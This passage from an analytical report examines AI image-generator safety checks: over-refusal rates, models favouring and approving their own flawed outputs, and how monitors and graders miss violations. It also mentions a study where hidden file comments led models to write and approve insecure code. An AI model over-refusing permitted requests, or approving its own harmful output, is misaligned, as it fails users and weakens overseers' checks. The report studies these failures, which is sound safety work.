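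If about ten or more prompts had succeeded against both models, the split among the prompts that succeeded against only one would have been statistically significant. So if the counts are right, most of the prompts that got an unsafe picture out of Images 2.0 failed with Sunburst. This may be partly luck, since every attempt gives a new picture. A user can try again, and a test with one attempt per prompt doesn't measure how often that works.

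The other two columns did change significantly. Both new models gave more safe pictures and had fewer requests blocked. The clearest improvement was on hateful content, where the share of safe pictures rose from 82.7% to 87.7% with Sunburst and 89.5% with Flare. OpenAI made about 60 such comparisons without correcting for their number and found twelve significant results, compared with about three expected by chance.

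For Images 2.0, the share of unsafe pictures shown was 0.87% in instant mode in the April card and 1.64% in the September card's baseline. Version 2.5 did no worse than Images 2.0 when OpenAI ran them side by side, but comparing April's 0.87% with September's 1.09% for Sunburst would make version 2.5 look less safe.

Several things could explain the gap. The second run produced new pictures, and the grader, policies and checks may have changed between runs. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the baseline ran in instant or thinking mode. In April, OpenAI counted a block only if the grader had found that the picture violated policy, but the September definition covers any test prompt that the system blocked, so it could include some harmless pictures. Comparisons between models are therefore reliable only within one card.

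The results by category show where the system depends on its checks. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's percentages for Sunburst, assuming that every block stopped a picture that would have been unsafe.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
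| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

Only about a tenth of the test prompts for sexual content led to a safe picture, and the checks blocked nearly all the rest. Political prompts mostly produced harmless pictures, so there were fewer for the checks to block. The difference may be partly due to how bluntly OpenAI worded the prompts in each category.

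The monitor did worst on wrongdoing, where it missed more than one unsafe case in five. These pictures may include forged documents and instructions, which the guard models tested by Zhu and colleagues also tended to miss. In theory, a reasoning monitor should do better on them than a classifier, but by this measure it still does much worse on them than on nudity.

The zero for extremism means little. The percentages in that row are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and with so few, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

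OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists a separate system card for Images 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. Version 2.6 also makes GIFs, and a monitor that judged each frame separately could miss a gesture that only the sequence shows. A monitor could also add delay. OpenAI says the fastest drawing time is six seconds, and GPT-4o took about five seconds to judge each picture in tests by Xu and colleagues. A judge that slow would nearly double the shortest wait.

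### What ten judgements by one grader can miss

All the figures for Images 2.0 depend on the automated grader. OpenAI ran it ten times per picture with high reasoning effort. Repetition works well against random mistakes. If each judgement had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, at least six of the ten would be wrong for about one picture in 6,800.

But the ten judgements are not independent if they come from the same model. If the grader doesn't recognize a certain number as a neo-Nazi code, it will probably pass the picture all ten times. If the monitor doesn't recognize the code either, the picture reaches the user and OpenAI's table counts it as a safe output. The miss doesn't lower recall either, because recall only covers pictures that the grader found violating.

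Mistakes by the grader could change the results considerably. In instant mode it passed 2,427 pictures. If 100 of those were in fact violations and both layers missed them too, the system would have caught 658 of 785 violating pictures, a recall of 83.8% instead of 96.1%. It would have shown 127 unsafe pictures (4.1% of the total) instead of 27. The 100 is invented, but it is only about 3% of the 3,112 pictures the grader judged, so an error of this size wouldn't be very surprising.

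The grader can also make the opposite mistake. If it labeled a harmless cartoon hateful and the monitor correctly let the cartoon through, OpenAI would count that as a miss. The monitor may therefore have been right about some of the 27 pictures.

How much the monitor and the grader have in common therefore matters, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which model it uses for either. OpenAI acknowledges in the card for 2.5 that automated labels may contain errors.

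People could check a random sample of the pictures that the grader passed. If reviewers looked at 300 of the 2,427 and found no violations, the true rate among all 2,427 would very likely be below 1%. The grader could still have missed up to about 24 violations, nearly as many as the 27 that OpenAI counted, so a useful check would need a larger sample. Reviewers also disagree about what violates a policy, but they are less likely to miss the same kinds of violations as the monitor.

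### The missing rate of false blocks

Neither card gives the share of permitted requests that the checks block, although OpenAI (2025) did report such a figure for GPT-4o. Readers can't infer it from the published measures either. For Images 2.0, OpenAI counted an output as safe if the grader passed it or a layer caught it. Every number in the table would therefore be the same even if the checks had blocked all 2,427 pictures that the grader passed.

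OpenAI could have calculated a related figure, because it had both the grader's and the layers' verdicts on these pictures. That figure would show how often the image layer flags pictures that the grader accepts. It would not be a clean measure of false blocks, because the prompts asked for forbidden content, and a provider may reasonably refuse such a request even if the picture would have been harmless. For the volleyball club, the more relevant test would use ordinary requests and have people judge whatever the checks block.

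At 4 billion pictures a week, even a false-block rate of 0.1% would mean about 4 million wrongly withheld pictures.

OpenAI does examine false alarms elsewhere. In November 2026 it published a card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (OpenAI, 2026). The card covers the classifier's performance across demographic groups and how to interpret its precision, which falls as false alarms increase, in "online evaluation" (normally a test on live traffic). Both subjects would also be useful in the cards for image generators, given the biases that Leu and colleagues found in nudity classifiers.

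### Other developers' checks

Like Microsoft, Google and Black Forest Labs check finished pictures. In its 2025 documentation for Imagen, an image generator on its cloud service, Google described safety filters for prompts and pictures and warned developers that they might receive fewer pictures than they requested. That year Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, let developers choose how tolerant its input and output moderation should be. The licence for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], a model people can download and run themselves, requires users to filter the results or review them by hand.

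These documents describe what a developer can set or must do, but not how often the checks fail. Outside tests can provide some of that information. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a public set of test prompts. The results were safe 52% of the time for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream, and both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

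According to XSafeAI, Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a harmful request and draw something milder, much as thinking mode does in Images 2.0. Seedream tends either to block a request or to let it through, and what gets through can be very unpleasant. In the earlier formula, Nano Banana Pro mainly lowers v, the share of violating pictures, while Seedream depends on its recall. Seedream's users are therefore less protected when a filter fails.

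Comparing the 52% with OpenAI's 99% doesn't establish that OpenAI's system is far safer, because the prompts, graders and definitions of "safe" differ, and a disturbing picture doesn't necessarily break Google's own policy. Outside testers normally receive only the pictures that a system releases. They can count the unsafe ones, but they can't calculate the output check's recall or false-block rate, because both depend on the pictures it withheld.

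## When the generator judges its own picture

OpenAI uses a separate monitor to check the finished picture, but a unified multimodal model could check its own. If the model finds that its picture breaks the policy, the product could withhold it or have the model draw another.

Self-checks work fairly well for ordinary mistakes, such as drawing three dogs when the user asked for two. There is much less evidence on harmful pictures, and that evidence is not very encouraging.

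### Why a model might catch its own mistakes

The simplest argument for a self-check is that the finished picture shows details the request left open, such as the swimsuits on the volleyball club's poster. This argument applies to any output check.

A generator may find it easier to recognise a fault in its picture than to avoid making one. Janus-Pro, an open unified model, builds a picture from 576 tokens and can't go back to change one. An unlucky early token can lead the later ones to show bare skin where there should have been a shirt. When the model checks the finished picture, it has the whole image to work from and only one question to answer.

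In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this with BAGEL, another open unified model. They taught it to draw a picture, write down what was wrong with it, and then either edit the picture or stop, for at most three rounds. They first trained it to imitate 29,529 examples in which GPT-5.5 had inspected another generator's pictures.

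It then practised on its own pictures. For each prompt, BAGEL made 16 different series of repairs to the same first picture, and an automatic checker scored every result. A series earned reward for its final score and for each improvement along the way. It lost reward for each edit that made the picture worse, and for stopping while the checker still found a fault. Training made the steps of the better series more likely, according to

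advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

with limits on extreme values. In the final test BAGEL worked without the checker. The test was GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| Version of BAGEL | First picture right | Final picture right | Wrong pictures repaired | Right pictures spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
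| Untrained, but made to inspect and edit | 71% | 77% | 27.6% | 3.6% |
| After imitation | 70% | 72% | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| After imitation and practice | 73% | 84% | 64.9% | 8.8% |

Fan and colleagues also checked whether BAGEL's internal activity indicated if a picture was right. A simple statistical readout of this activity ranked a right picture above a wrong one about 80% of the time, and practice hardly changed this. The researchers conclude that BAGEL already had the information and learned to act on it.

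This supports the argument, with one large reservation. After practice, BAGEL made the maximum three edits to practically every picture, including those that were right from the start. It had become good at repairs but had not learned when to leave a picture alone, which a safety check must know. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ordinary pictures break the rules and the model redraws all 1,000. At BAGEL's rates, it would fix six or seven of the 10 and spoil 87 of the other 990. A provider would want to redraw only the pictures that a check has flagged, so the results would depend heavily on how good the check is.

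Choosing between pictures is a better test of judgement, and BAGEL improved results by doing so. A version of the model drew four pictures for each prompt, and BAGEL picked one. Its picks were right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a single picture.

Other researchers train the judging step directly. In *UniRL-Zero* (2025), a unified model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a picture matches its prompt, and training made its answers more accurate and its corrections more successful. The training pictures came from Flux, a different generator, so the model wasn't learning from its own mistakes. *UniCorn* (2026) instead teaches a model to judge and correct its pictures using data the model generates itself. In *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks* (2026), a model analyses a failed picture and plans a new attempt, up to three times, and the researchers keep each series of attempts that ends in a pass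 as training data. If the analysing model misses a fault, the faulty picture goes into the data as a success.

These works mainly aim to make a picture match its prompt rather than to make it safe. When a user asks for something forbidden, the picture that matches best may be the worst violation, and a model that keeps revising its drafts to match the prompt will get closer to it. Judging its own drafts would help safety only if the model checked in each round whether the picture breaks the policy.

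### Why it might approve them anyway

The main argument against self-checks is that a model may draw harmful content it doesn't recognise, such as an obscure hate symbol, and then approve it.

A model's recall can be much lower on its own pictures than on a test set. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of forbidden picture and the model recognises 900 of them. It was trained to avoid what it recognises, so it draws only 5% of those, or 45, by accident. It also draws all 100 kinds it doesn't recognise. It can therefore catch at most 45 of its 145 violating pictures, a recall of 31%. On a test with one picture of every kind, its recall would be 90%.

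In general, let k be the share of harms that the model recognises, s the chance that it draws one of these anyway, and d the chance that it draws one it doesn't recognise. Then

recall on its own pictures = k · s / (k · s + (1 − k) · d)

A separate judge that also recognised 90% of the harms, but whose misses were unrelated to the generator's, would catch about 130 of the 145 pictures. These numbers are invented and rather extreme, since no real model draws everything it fails to recognise. But whenever a model is more likely to draw harms it doesn't recognise, it will tend to catch fewer of its own harmful pictures than such a judge would.

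Recall can fall when the generator gets safer, as in OpenAI's thinking mode. If better training lowers s from 5% to 1%, the self-check's recall drops from 31% to 8%. If the model has had no safety training, so that s and d are both 100%, recall is the full 90%. Self-checks should therefore be most useful for models with little other protection.

A unified model may also be unable to describe what it can draw. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) examines this gap in descriptions from memory and includes a safety experiment on Janus-Pro that uses a harmless subject in place of forbidden content. The gap may be smaller in a self-check, however, because the model has the picture as input.

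### How UniSAFE measured self-judgement

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own outputs as part of a larger safety test with 6,802 cases in seven tasks. Four tasks produce pictures: drawing from text, editing an image, combining two images, and editing in several steps. The other three produce text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the material, and human reviewers removed cases that didn't fit their category or were unlikely to produce the intended harm. Many cases combine inputs that look harmless separately.

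The researchers tested two commercial models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5) and 13 open ones. Three models served as outside judges for all the outputs: GPT-5-nano, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models tested on the text tasks. Each judge decided whether an output broke the rules and rated it 1 for safe, 2 for moderate risk or 3 for high risk. Refusals were scored 0. The published figures are averages of the three judges' results.

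When the models generated pictures from text, the judges found 26.4% of GPT-5's outputs unsafe, 44.0% of Gemini's and 73.1% of those from Qwen-Image, an open model. Across all tasks, 6% to 13% of GPT-5's outputs were unsafe on the three that produce text, compared with 26% to 35% on the four that produce pictures. This may mean that a model can apply a rule in text that it fails to apply while drawing, which would be a reason to check the picture in text afterward. The comparison is rough, however, because the two groups of tasks cover partly different harms.

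To measure self-judgement, Lee and colleagues defined a Self-Awareness Score. Let R(y) be 1 if the outside judge finds output y unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let S(y) be the model's own verdict in the same form. For N outputs,

SAS = (1/N) Σ 1[R(y) = S(y)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two verdicts agree and 0 when they don't, so the score is the share of outputs on which they agree. Most models scored around 60% and had high risk ratings. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating, but its SAS was also low. Lee and colleagues read this as a trade-off between producing safe outputs and recognising unsafe ones.

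They also report cases in which a model recognised a harmful request and produced the harmful output anyway. A self-check could help a lot here, because the product would only have to block what the model already judged harmful. None of the open models had such a block, and none refused anything in the test.

### What agreement leaves out

A score of 60% sounds like something between a coin toss and a decent judge, but it may be worth nothing. If 26% of outputs are unsafe, a model that always answers "safe" agrees with the outside judge 74% of the time. If a model flags a share b of its outputs at random, and a share u are unsafe, then

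agreement by chance = u · b + (1 − u) · (1 − b)

With u = 26% and b = 30%, this gives 59.6%. By contrast, about 60% of many open models' text-to-image outputs were unsafe, so these models could have scored about 60% on that task by always answering "unsafe". The published score is an average for each model, so it doesn't show how well the models judged pictures in particular or how far above chance they were.

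Agreement also hides the kind of mistake. With r for recall and f for the share of safe outputs that the model flags,

SAS = u · r + (1 − u) · (1 − f)

so very different checks can have the same score. Here are two invented ones, each judging 100 pictures of which 26 are unsafe.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures caught | 6 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| Safe pictures blocked | 0 of 74 | 18 of 74 |
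| Recall | 23% | 92% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 24% |
| SAS | 80% | 80% |

The lenient check would let most of the harmful pictures through, while the strict one would withhold about a quarter of the harmless ones. A provider would have to know which check it was getting. Lee and colleagues could have reported both rates using only the verdicts that already go into the SAS.

The outside judges' ratings are also less certain than they look. Three people rated a sample of the outputs, and their average ratings correlated very highly with the judges' (0.962). This correlation compares 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task. It shows that the judges and people agree on which systems are riskier, but they could still disagree about many individual pictures.

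The judges disagreed with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 49.0% of Janus-Pro's text-to-image outputs unsafe and GPT-5-nano found 78.7%, so their verdicts differed on at least 29.7% of the outputs. A self-check can agree with only one of them on each of those outputs, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed about 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own text outputs, and the other two judges were related to models in the test. The picture results show no obvious favouritism, since Gemini 2.5 Pro found a larger share of Gemini's text-to-image outputs unsafe than the Qwen judge did. On text prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most lenient judge of its own answers, but it was also the most lenient judge of every other model's.

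Refusals are another problem, because Lee and colleagues don't explain how they enter the SAS. GPT-5's average risk rating for drawing from text was 0.78. If 26.4% of all requests led to an unsafe output, rated at least 2, those outputs contribute at least 0.53 to the average. At most 25% of requests can then have led to a safe picture, rated 1, which leaves at least 48% as refusals, rated 0. With that many refusals, how they are counted could decide the result.

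Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests, draws 50 pictures, and judges 40 of the pictures correctly. Its SAS is 80% if the refusals are left out. If they are included and both the judge and the model label every refusal safe, the SAS rises to 90%. If the model instead labels the refusals unsafe because the requests were harmful, it disagrees with the judge on all 50, and the SAS is 40%. Lee and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well a model recognises harmful prompts, so the last case is possible. GPT-5's low score could then be a side effect of its caution.

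For Gemini, Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to generate the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the text tasks. If Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the pictures, Gemini's result isn't a self-check, because a closely related model judged the generator's pictures.

### A model that labels its own harmful pictures

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) comes closer to a practical test, because the model's judgments of its own pictures have consequences. The method works on models that build pictures from tokens, each of which has a vector in a list called the codebook.

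The model first draws pictures for a set of risky prompts and labels the harmful ones itself. It then rewrites the prompts that led to harmful pictures, replacing the unsafe terms, and draws again. For n pairs of prompts, the method averages the differences between the vectors Fᵘ of the harmful version and Fˢ of the safe one:

E = (1/n) Σ (Fᵘ − Fˢ)

The content that the two versions share should mostly cancel out, leaving the harmful part. The method finds the main directions in E, removes them from the codebook, and then adjusts the codebook using safe pictures to restore image quality. The process can be repeated with more pairs.

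With the smaller Janus-Pro model, the share of pictures with sexual content on one common set of test prompts fell from 12% to 4%, and the share with violence fell from 39% to 21%. Separate classifiers measured these shares, not the model itself. But one of them, NudeNet, got fewer than half of the sexual pictures right in tests by Xu and colleagues, so the true rates may be higher.

The model's verdicts must have been right fairly often for this to work, and the paper reports that they were consistent with human judgements on common benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with scores near 60% in *UniSAFE*. The types of harm probably explain part of the difference, since nudity and blood are visible, while *UniSAFE* also includes forged documents and misuse of brands. Janus-Pro also has little safety training, and the earlier formula predicts that such a model can catch a large share of its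 own violations.

The share of sexual pictures fell from 12.8% to 6.6%, 4.6% and 4.1% over the first three rounds, then stayed there for two more. Perhaps the model couldn't recognise the remaining pictures as sexual, though the removal method may instead have reached its limit. The paper warns that a model's labelling errors can carry over into later rounds.

### When the output is the model's own earlier turn

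A model's judgment of the same output may depend on where that output appears in the conversation, as well as on what the model knows. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models for this in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using code, actions with software tools, and written text, but not pictures.

In the basic setup, a model writes code and then rates it from 0 to 10. The researchers varied where the code appeared. In one version, it was part of the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it was in the model's own previous turn, and the user asked for a rating in a follow-up question. In a third, the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. They also had models rate other models' code in the same formats, to separate the effect of format from that of authorship.

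For coding problems, automatic tests established which solutions worked. When the model rated code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working solution gets a better rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. Most of the change came from higher ratings for failing code, where inflated ratings do the most harm. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code that GPT-5 had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all formats.

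The effect on safety decisions could be larger. In one experiment, the researchers hid comments in a project's files that led models to write insecure code. The models were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when asked as a follow-up. Changes that large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't reliably help.

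Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Ratings usually moved by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias came from the output's position in the conversation, combined with the model really having produced it.

A chat product would create the same setup if it asked the model, right after drawing, whether the picture is acceptable. It is unknown whether pictures produce the same bias. In some products a tool draws the picture and returns it as a separate message, which may weaken the effect, while in others the picture's tokens are part of the model's own turn.

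To detect this bias, a developer has to test a self-check on pictures from the generator itself. A fixed set of pictures from elsewhere would not reveal the bias, or the mistakes that the model both makes when drawing and overlooks when judging.

### When a model prefers its own work

Even in a new conversation, models tend to favour their own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each caption 4,500 photos. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores.

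A model may score its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers compared its scores with those of the other judges. They averaged each judge's scores for each author's captions and adjusted for how strict the judge was and how widely its scores varied. For each author, they then calculated how far each judge's adjusted score was from the average of all the judges, in standard deviations. A positive figure for a model's own captions means it scored them higher, after the adjustments, than the other judges did on average.

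All 12 figures were positive. GPT-4o's was 0.55 with human captions for comparison and 1.08 without them, and InternVL2.5-8B's was about 3 in both cases. With only 12 judges, a figure of 3 is close to the maximum. It means that InternVL was almost the only judge to rate its captions so highly, but not necessarily that it added many points.

One example looks more like a repeated error than favouritism. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks. Presumably it misread the photo the same way both times, and a model checking its own picture could also repeat an error.

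Models also tended to favour captions from related models. Among four models built on the Qwen language models, nine of the 12 scores for one another's captions were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions from two later models that had reused parts of its training. A safety monitor from the same family as the generator may therefore show some of this bias, though Koyama and colleagues studied only captions.

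The preference persists in newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without the authors' names and in random order. For a given answer, the measure of bias was

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own author

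All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed this average by less than a tenth of a position, which fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that stated authorship matters little.

Koyama and colleagues suspect that models give high scores to text they would have been likely to write themselves. This may apply less to pictures. Janus-Pro, for instance, processes pictures differently when it reads them than when it draws them, so a picture it was likely to draw won't necessarily seem familiar afterward. Researchers could test this by having two generators judge their own and each other's pictures, then comparing the verdicts with people's.

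### A fresh context, a different model or a written policy

The easiest remedy is to put the picture into a new conversation, as material from the user. Khullar and colleagues recommend this for code, where it removed most of the bias they found. It takes some extra computation, because the model can't reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The provider can preserve the context by copying the user's request into the new conversation. But the judges in the studies of captions and medical answers also worked in new conversations, and they still favoured their own work. A new conversation also won't help the model recognise a symbol it hasn't learned.

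A different model can help with that, if its gaps are different. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of violating pictures. If m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁ · m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of violating pictures and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% get past both, or 10 of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, or 55 pictures. If the misses coincide completely, the second check catches nothing new and 100 get through. If the second check instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, only 30 get through. That makes it a better addition than a closely related model that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.5.

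Nobody seems to have published this correlation for an image generator and its monitor. Until someone does, choosing a judge from another developer is a reasonable precaution but no guarantee, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet data. Koyama and colleagues found strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies.

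Another option is a panel of models, such as the one Koyama and colleagues built by combining five models and weighting them to match human ratings. The panel's preference for any one model's captions was much smaller, and it agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone did. But all five models had to run for every caption, which would be expensive for billions of pictures. A provider could reserve a panel for doubtful cases, or use it to test a cheaper monitor.

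A written policy helps where the model lacks a rule. If the policy describes the hate symbol, a model that can recognise the shape may catch it. Detailed instructions helped GPT-5.4 a good deal in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. A policy doesn't help if the model misreads the picture, as Gemini did with the beehives, and it doesn't seem to stop self-preference. In the medical study, models favoured their own answers whether or not they had written criteria for accuracy, usefulness and completeness.

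The remedies address different causes, so a provider can combine them. With only one model, having it judge the picture in a new conversation with a detailed policy is clearly better than asking it a follow-up question. If the provider can use a second model as the judge, that model should be as unlike the generator as possible, even if that means losing some accuracy.

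## Choosing how strict the check should be

Any model that judges pictures will sometimes be unsure, so the provider has to decide how much doubt is enough to withhold a picture. A lower threshold catches more prohibited pictures but blocks more permitted ones. If the provider can say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, a short calculation gives the best threshold.

### The blocking rule

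Let p be the probability that a picture breaks the policy, C_miss the cost of showing a violating picture, and C_false the cost of a false block. Correct decisions cost nothing. Showing the picture then has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false. The provider should block when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p · (C_miss + C_false) > C_false, or

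p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody has to assign a dollar value to either.

If wrongly refusing a picture and missing a violation are equally bad, the provider should block pictures that have more than a 50% chance of breaking the rules. If a miss is 50 times worse, the threshold drops to 1/51, or about 2%. The provider should then withhold the volleyball club's poster if it has a 3% chance of breaking the rules on sexual content, even though it is almost certainly fine. Blocking 100 such posters would, on average, wrongly refuse 97 clubs and prevent three violations, which would do as much harm as 150 wrongful refusals.

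The ratio depends on the type of content, so a single threshold for all content makes little sense. A rude word on a birthday card may be no worse than a false block, while most people would consider a sexual picture of a real child thousands of times worse. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%.

How strict the check should be also depends on what happens after a block. A needless redraw, as in DALL·E 3, bothers the user much less than a needless refusal. If it is a tenth as bad, and a miss is still 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, so a system that redraws can use a stricter check.

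The rule only works if p means what it says, so that about 2% of the pictures with p = 2% really do break the policy. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. A classifier's score may be calibrated for its training pictures but not for real use, where violations are much rarer. If half the training pictures were violations, the provider can correct a score s with

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) · v / (1 − v)

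where v is the share of violating pictures in real use. Suppose v is one in 1,000. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix, but only 9 to 999 in real use, so p is about 0.9%. With a threshold of 2%, the provider should show this picture, and should block only at scores above roughly 0.95. (The correction assumes that violating pictures look much the same in both places, and likewise for permitted ones.) A provider that put the 2% threshold straight on the raw score would block far too much.

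Some reasoning monitors answer only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to set a threshold on. The provider can run such a monitor several times and block if any answer is "block", or write into the policy what to do in doubtful cases. Both methods make the check stricter, but neither gives much control over how strict it becomes.

### When most blocks are mistakes

The rarity of violations also means that even an accurate check can block more permitted pictures than violating ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures violate policy. The check has a recall of 96%, close to what OpenAI measured for the two layers of Images 2.0 in instant mode, and blocks 1% of permitted pictures, a figure invented for this example. It then blocks 96 violating pictures and 999 permitted ones, so only about one blocked picture in 11 breaks the rules.

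Even with that many false blocks, the check may be well worth having. If a false block counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, showing everything would do 100 × 50 = 5,000 units of harm. With the check, the total is 4 × 50 for the misses plus 999 for the false blocks, or 1,199. If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false block, the total is 1,039 with the check and 1,000 without it, so the provider would do slightly better without it.

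The next table adds two more invented settings, one stricter and one more lenient. Each of the last four columns gives the total harm, measured in false blocks, for a different view of how bad a miss is.

| Setting | Recall | False-block rate | Miss 10 times worse | 50 times | 500 times | 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Lenient | 85% | 0.2% | 350 | 950 | 7,700 | 30,200 |
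| Middle | 96% | 1% | 1,039 | 1,199 | 2,999 | 8,999 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 5,005 | 5,045 | 5,495 | 6,995 |

At a factor of 50, the lenient setting is best and the strict one is slightly worse than no check at all. The strict setting is best only at factors above about 1,300, because it catches three more violations than the middle one but blocks 3,996 more harmless pictures. By comparison, going from no check to the lenient setting stops 85 violations and adds about 200 false blocks, or between two and three per violation stopped.

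Two people who agree on every fact about a check can still disagree about how strict it should be, and both can be right given how bad they think a miss is. If they knew the rates of misses and wrongful refusals, they could at least argue about how to weigh one against the other, but developers rarely publish both rates together.

### The one card with both error rates

In March 2025, OpenAI published two results from safety testing of GPT-4o's image generator. Outside testers, some from the data company Scale AI, had first used various tricks to try to get forbidden pictures out of the system, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI then turned thousands of these conversations into an automated test. "Not unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the policy, and "not over-refused" is one minus the over-refusal rate.

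OpenAI measured the system with only the checks on prompts and finished pictures, then with the chat model also able to refuse. It repeated both measurements on synthetic conversations that a model wrote to probe each part of the policy, and on prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test set | Chat model can refuse | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | No | 0.955 | 0.941 |
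| Human red-teaming | Yes | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | No | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | Yes | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | No | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-world scenarios | Yes | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human red-teaming set, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both percentages are of the same number of requests, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the system wrongly refused about five more requests for every unsafe picture it prevented. By the blocking rule, the refusals were worth having if an unsafe picture is more than about five times as bad as a false refusal. Most people would probably agree that hate propaganda is that much worse. On the synthetic conversations, the same calculation gives nearly 12 more false refusals for every unsafe picture prevented.

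Ordinary users would see much lower rates than these. Red-teamers test the limits of a policy, so even their permitted requests tend to be close to breaking it. On the real-world prompts, over-refusal was 0.7% with the chat model's refusals and 0.4% without them. That is probably closer to what a volleyball club would experience, but OpenAI drew these prompts from its safety categories too, so they don't represent everyday traffic. For the same reason, the 7% of unsafe results on this set is not the rate to expect for ordinary requests such as posters and birthday cards.

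The trade-off between preventing unsafe output and refusing acceptable requests was largest where the policy had the most exceptions. OpenAI allowed violence in creative work and hateful symbols in critical or educational settings, so whether a request for a battlefield or a history poster was acceptable depended on the details. On 1,266 red-teaming examples of violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the chat model's refusals lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. Both changes were much smaller on 364 examples of erotic content.

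A chat model that refuses before an image is generated can judge only the request, which may be why it refused so many harmless requests. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the safer image generators also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Changing the threshold trades unsafe pictures against unnecessary refusals, but a better model or monitor can reduce both. For instance, Images 2.5 blocked fewer requests than Images 2.0 without a measurable rise in unsafe pictures.

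### The settings developers can change

A maker of children's books and a maker of horror games would weigh mistakes differently in the formula, so several providers let developers choose how strict the checks are.

| Service | Setting | Choices | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI image models | Moderation | Auto, low | Auto |
| Google Imagen (older) | Safety filter | Block most, some or few | Block some |
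| Google Imagen (older) | People | All ages, adults only, none | Depends on the model |
| Google Gemini API | Filter for each category | Block most, some or few, or off | Off |
| FLUX | Safety tolerance | 0 (strictest) to 5 | 2 |

OpenAI introduced its moderation setting with gpt-image-1, and its current developer reference, *Create image*, still lists the same two levels. "Auto" is the standard filter, which among other things limits content that may be unsuitable for young people. "Low" filters less, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how much less or for which kinds of content. OpenAI filters all prompts and pictures at either level.

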